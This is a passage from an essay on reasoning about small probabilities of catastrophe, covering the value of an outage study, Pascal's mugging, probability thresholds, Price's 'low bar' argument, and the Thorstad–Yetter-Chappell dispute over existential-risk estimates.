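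Suppose a reserve of spare transformers would cost $20 billion and halve the risk, and governments are willing to spend $2 million for each death they expect to prevent. At a total risk of 12 in a million, the reserve would prevent 6,000 expected deaths, worth $12 billion, so it isn't worth buying. If the outage study found 0.1, the total would rise to 58 in a million, and the reserve would be worth $58 billion, or $38 billion more than it costs. The study has an 18% chance of that result, so its expected value is about $7 billion. Even if it were far less reliable than this assumes, a study costing $5 million would be worth much more than its price.

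The study is valuable only because one of its possible results would change the decision. If the reserve cost $100 billion, neither result would justify buying it, so the study would be no use in deciding whether to buy it.

On the same figures, many sacrifices would not be justified. A precaution likely to kill 20,000 people, say by switching off systems that hospitals need, would do more harm than good even if it removed the danger completely. Most precautions remove only part of a danger, so people should compare the harm a precaution would do with the deaths it can be expected to prevent, not with the billion deaths in the story.

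### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying probabilities by stakes can also lead to absurd decisions. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the original version of the story in *Pascal's Muggle*, the stranger who wants five dollars threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people. Each added ^ stands for repeating the previous operation. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger.

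The stranger needs only a few symbols to name this number, so a prior based on a claim's complexity shrinks far more slowly than the number grows. A person can therefore be almost certain that the stranger is lying and still calculate an enormous number of expected deaths from refusing. Everyone agrees that the threat is almost certainly false, and the problem is deciding what to do.

One popular answer, that the stranger might just as well kill the people if you do pay, works only if the two possibilities cancel exactly. Any slight tendency for people to keep their word, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would be enough to favor paying. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, consider this a deeper problem than the St. Petersburg paradox, which concerns a gamble with infinite expected winnings, and propose a "many muggers" solution that keeps classical decision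 theory.

Another answer is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Condorcet suggested about 1 in 100,000, and the mathematician Émile Borel suggested 1 in a million. The famine's probability of 12 in a million is above both. But spread evenly over 20 years, it is 0.6 in a million per year, which is below Borel's threshold even though the danger is the same.

Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, roughly estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries an 8 in a million risk of serious injury. If that risk were small enough to ignore, people could ignore it at every crossing, and many more would be hit. Lewis argues that a risk shouldn't count as Pascal's mugging if at least one reasonable way of dividing it up gives a probability of one in a million or more. Pilots train for engine failures they will probably never see, and astronomers look for asteroids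 that have perhaps a one in a million chance per century of causing a global catastrophe. Anyone who thinks these efforts cost too much would have to show it with an ordinary cost-benefit calculation.

The famine also differs from the mugging because its stakes have a limit. The friend can't make the expected deaths arbitrarily large by raising the death toll, since there are only about 8 billion people. If the probability were one in 10^15, a billion deaths would amount to a millionth of an expected death, which the listener could ignore.

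### A low bar for taking a danger seriously

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the worse a possible harm is, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) compares emergency rooms with courts. Doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Each puts the burden of proof on the side whose mistakes would do more harm.

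Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers warned for hours that the cold could make the seals on its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a disaster risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the real risk nearer 1 in 100. Price thinks anyone who wants to set aside the danger of extinction from AI has to meet a far stricter standard, and criticizes the journal *Nature* for dismissing that danger in an editorial without the expertise to do so.

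Price suggests the risk of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough upper limit on acceptable risk. The comparison depends on how one divides up the risk. There are about 100,000 flights a day, so a limit that is strict for a single flight still allows some three or four serious accidents a year across aviation. Before applying the limit to AI, one would have to decide what in AI corresponds to a single flight.

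Price recognizes that a low enough bar might prohibit almost anything, but replies that we have to rely on the experts who raise the concern, and that people's probabilities for disaster from AI are far from tiny. Neither reply helps with the famine, where the estimate is tiny and the friend is not an expert. It seems better to set the bar according to what the warning is supposed to justify. Very little support is needed to justify a phone call to a grid engineer, and far more to justify a $20 billion reserve. Even the bar for a study can't be zero, because the friend could invent 10,000 sketches, and studying them all at $5 million each would cost $50 billion.

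### Thorstad and Yetter-Chappell on small probabilities

The dispute between Thorstad and Yetter-Chappell over the 1% figure, mentioned at the start, is about how much weight an argument may place on the stakes. Thorstad had written that preventing extinction has astronomical value only if we live in a "time of perils", when the risk is high but will soon fall and stay low. Otherwise, humanity would survive one catastrophe only to die in the next. Thorstad thought this hypothesis was probably false.

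Yetter-Chappell argues in *Rule high stakes in, not out* (2025) that a high-stakes model can't be ignored just because it is probably false. Suppose a project would save 1,000 lives according to one model of the future and a billion according to another. If the first model has a probability of 99% and the second 1%, the expected number of lives saved is about 10 million, nearly all of it from the second. The second model's contribution would fall to 1,000 lives only if its probability were one in a million. An estimate of the stakes based only on the most likely model can therefore be very wrong, however good that model is.

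Thorstad uses the term "nontrivial probability gambit" for giving an implausible claim a probability such as 1%, without new evidence, and relying on the high stakes to make it matter. The time of perils hypothesis usually combines several claims: that the risk this century is as high as 10% or 20%, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to give that combination a probability of 1% rather than one in 10^15. Each further use of the gambit also lowers the probability of the whole argument. If an argument needs four separate claims and each gets 1%, the chance that all four are true is one in 100 million.

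*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects that the stakes are high unless the probability of an enormous future falls as fast as its value rises, and that any doubt about this leaves some credence in high stakes. But that credence could be minuscule. One of Thorstad's readers imagined asking seven-year-olds to choose between three laws of gravity, two of them wildly wrong. Giving each wrong law a few per cent, out of modesty, would produce an absurd average. People who list routes to disaster make a similar mistake when they refuse to give any of them a very small probability.

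Another reader argued that both sides end up with extreme probabilities, because anyone who gives the time of perils a 10% chance seems committed to an almost impossibly low risk of extinction in the distant future. The reader later withdrew the objection. If the risk in the Nth century is about 1 in N, the chance of lasting N centuries also falls roughly as 1/N, and the expected length of the future is still infinite. Estimating the risk in the millionth century at one in a million doesn't seem overconfident for a civilization that has already lasted that long.

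Yetter-Chappell is right about the arithmetic, and right that a sceptic's near-certainty needs support too. He complains that Thorstad treats his own priors as justified by default and expects everyone else to argue against them. But Thorstad has the better argument about where a 1% estimate should come from. Yetter-Chappell allows people to give a claim negligible credence if they think it deserves it, which is how he dismisses Pascal's muggers, so his principle can't show that any particular claim deserves 1%. In *X risk agnosticism* he leans towards a 1% risk of existential catastrophe but admits that such figures are "basically made-up numbers".

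High stakes are a good reason to keep investigating a small probability, but they aren't evidence that it is larger. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* treats them as a reason to investigate when it argues that even a 1% chance of superintelligent AI within five years is too much to neglect. The listener should likewise treat a billion possible famine deaths as a reason to pay for the outage study. If the study finds a probability of 0.002, the listener should still lower the estimate for all three triggers to about 1 in a million, however many people the famine would kill.
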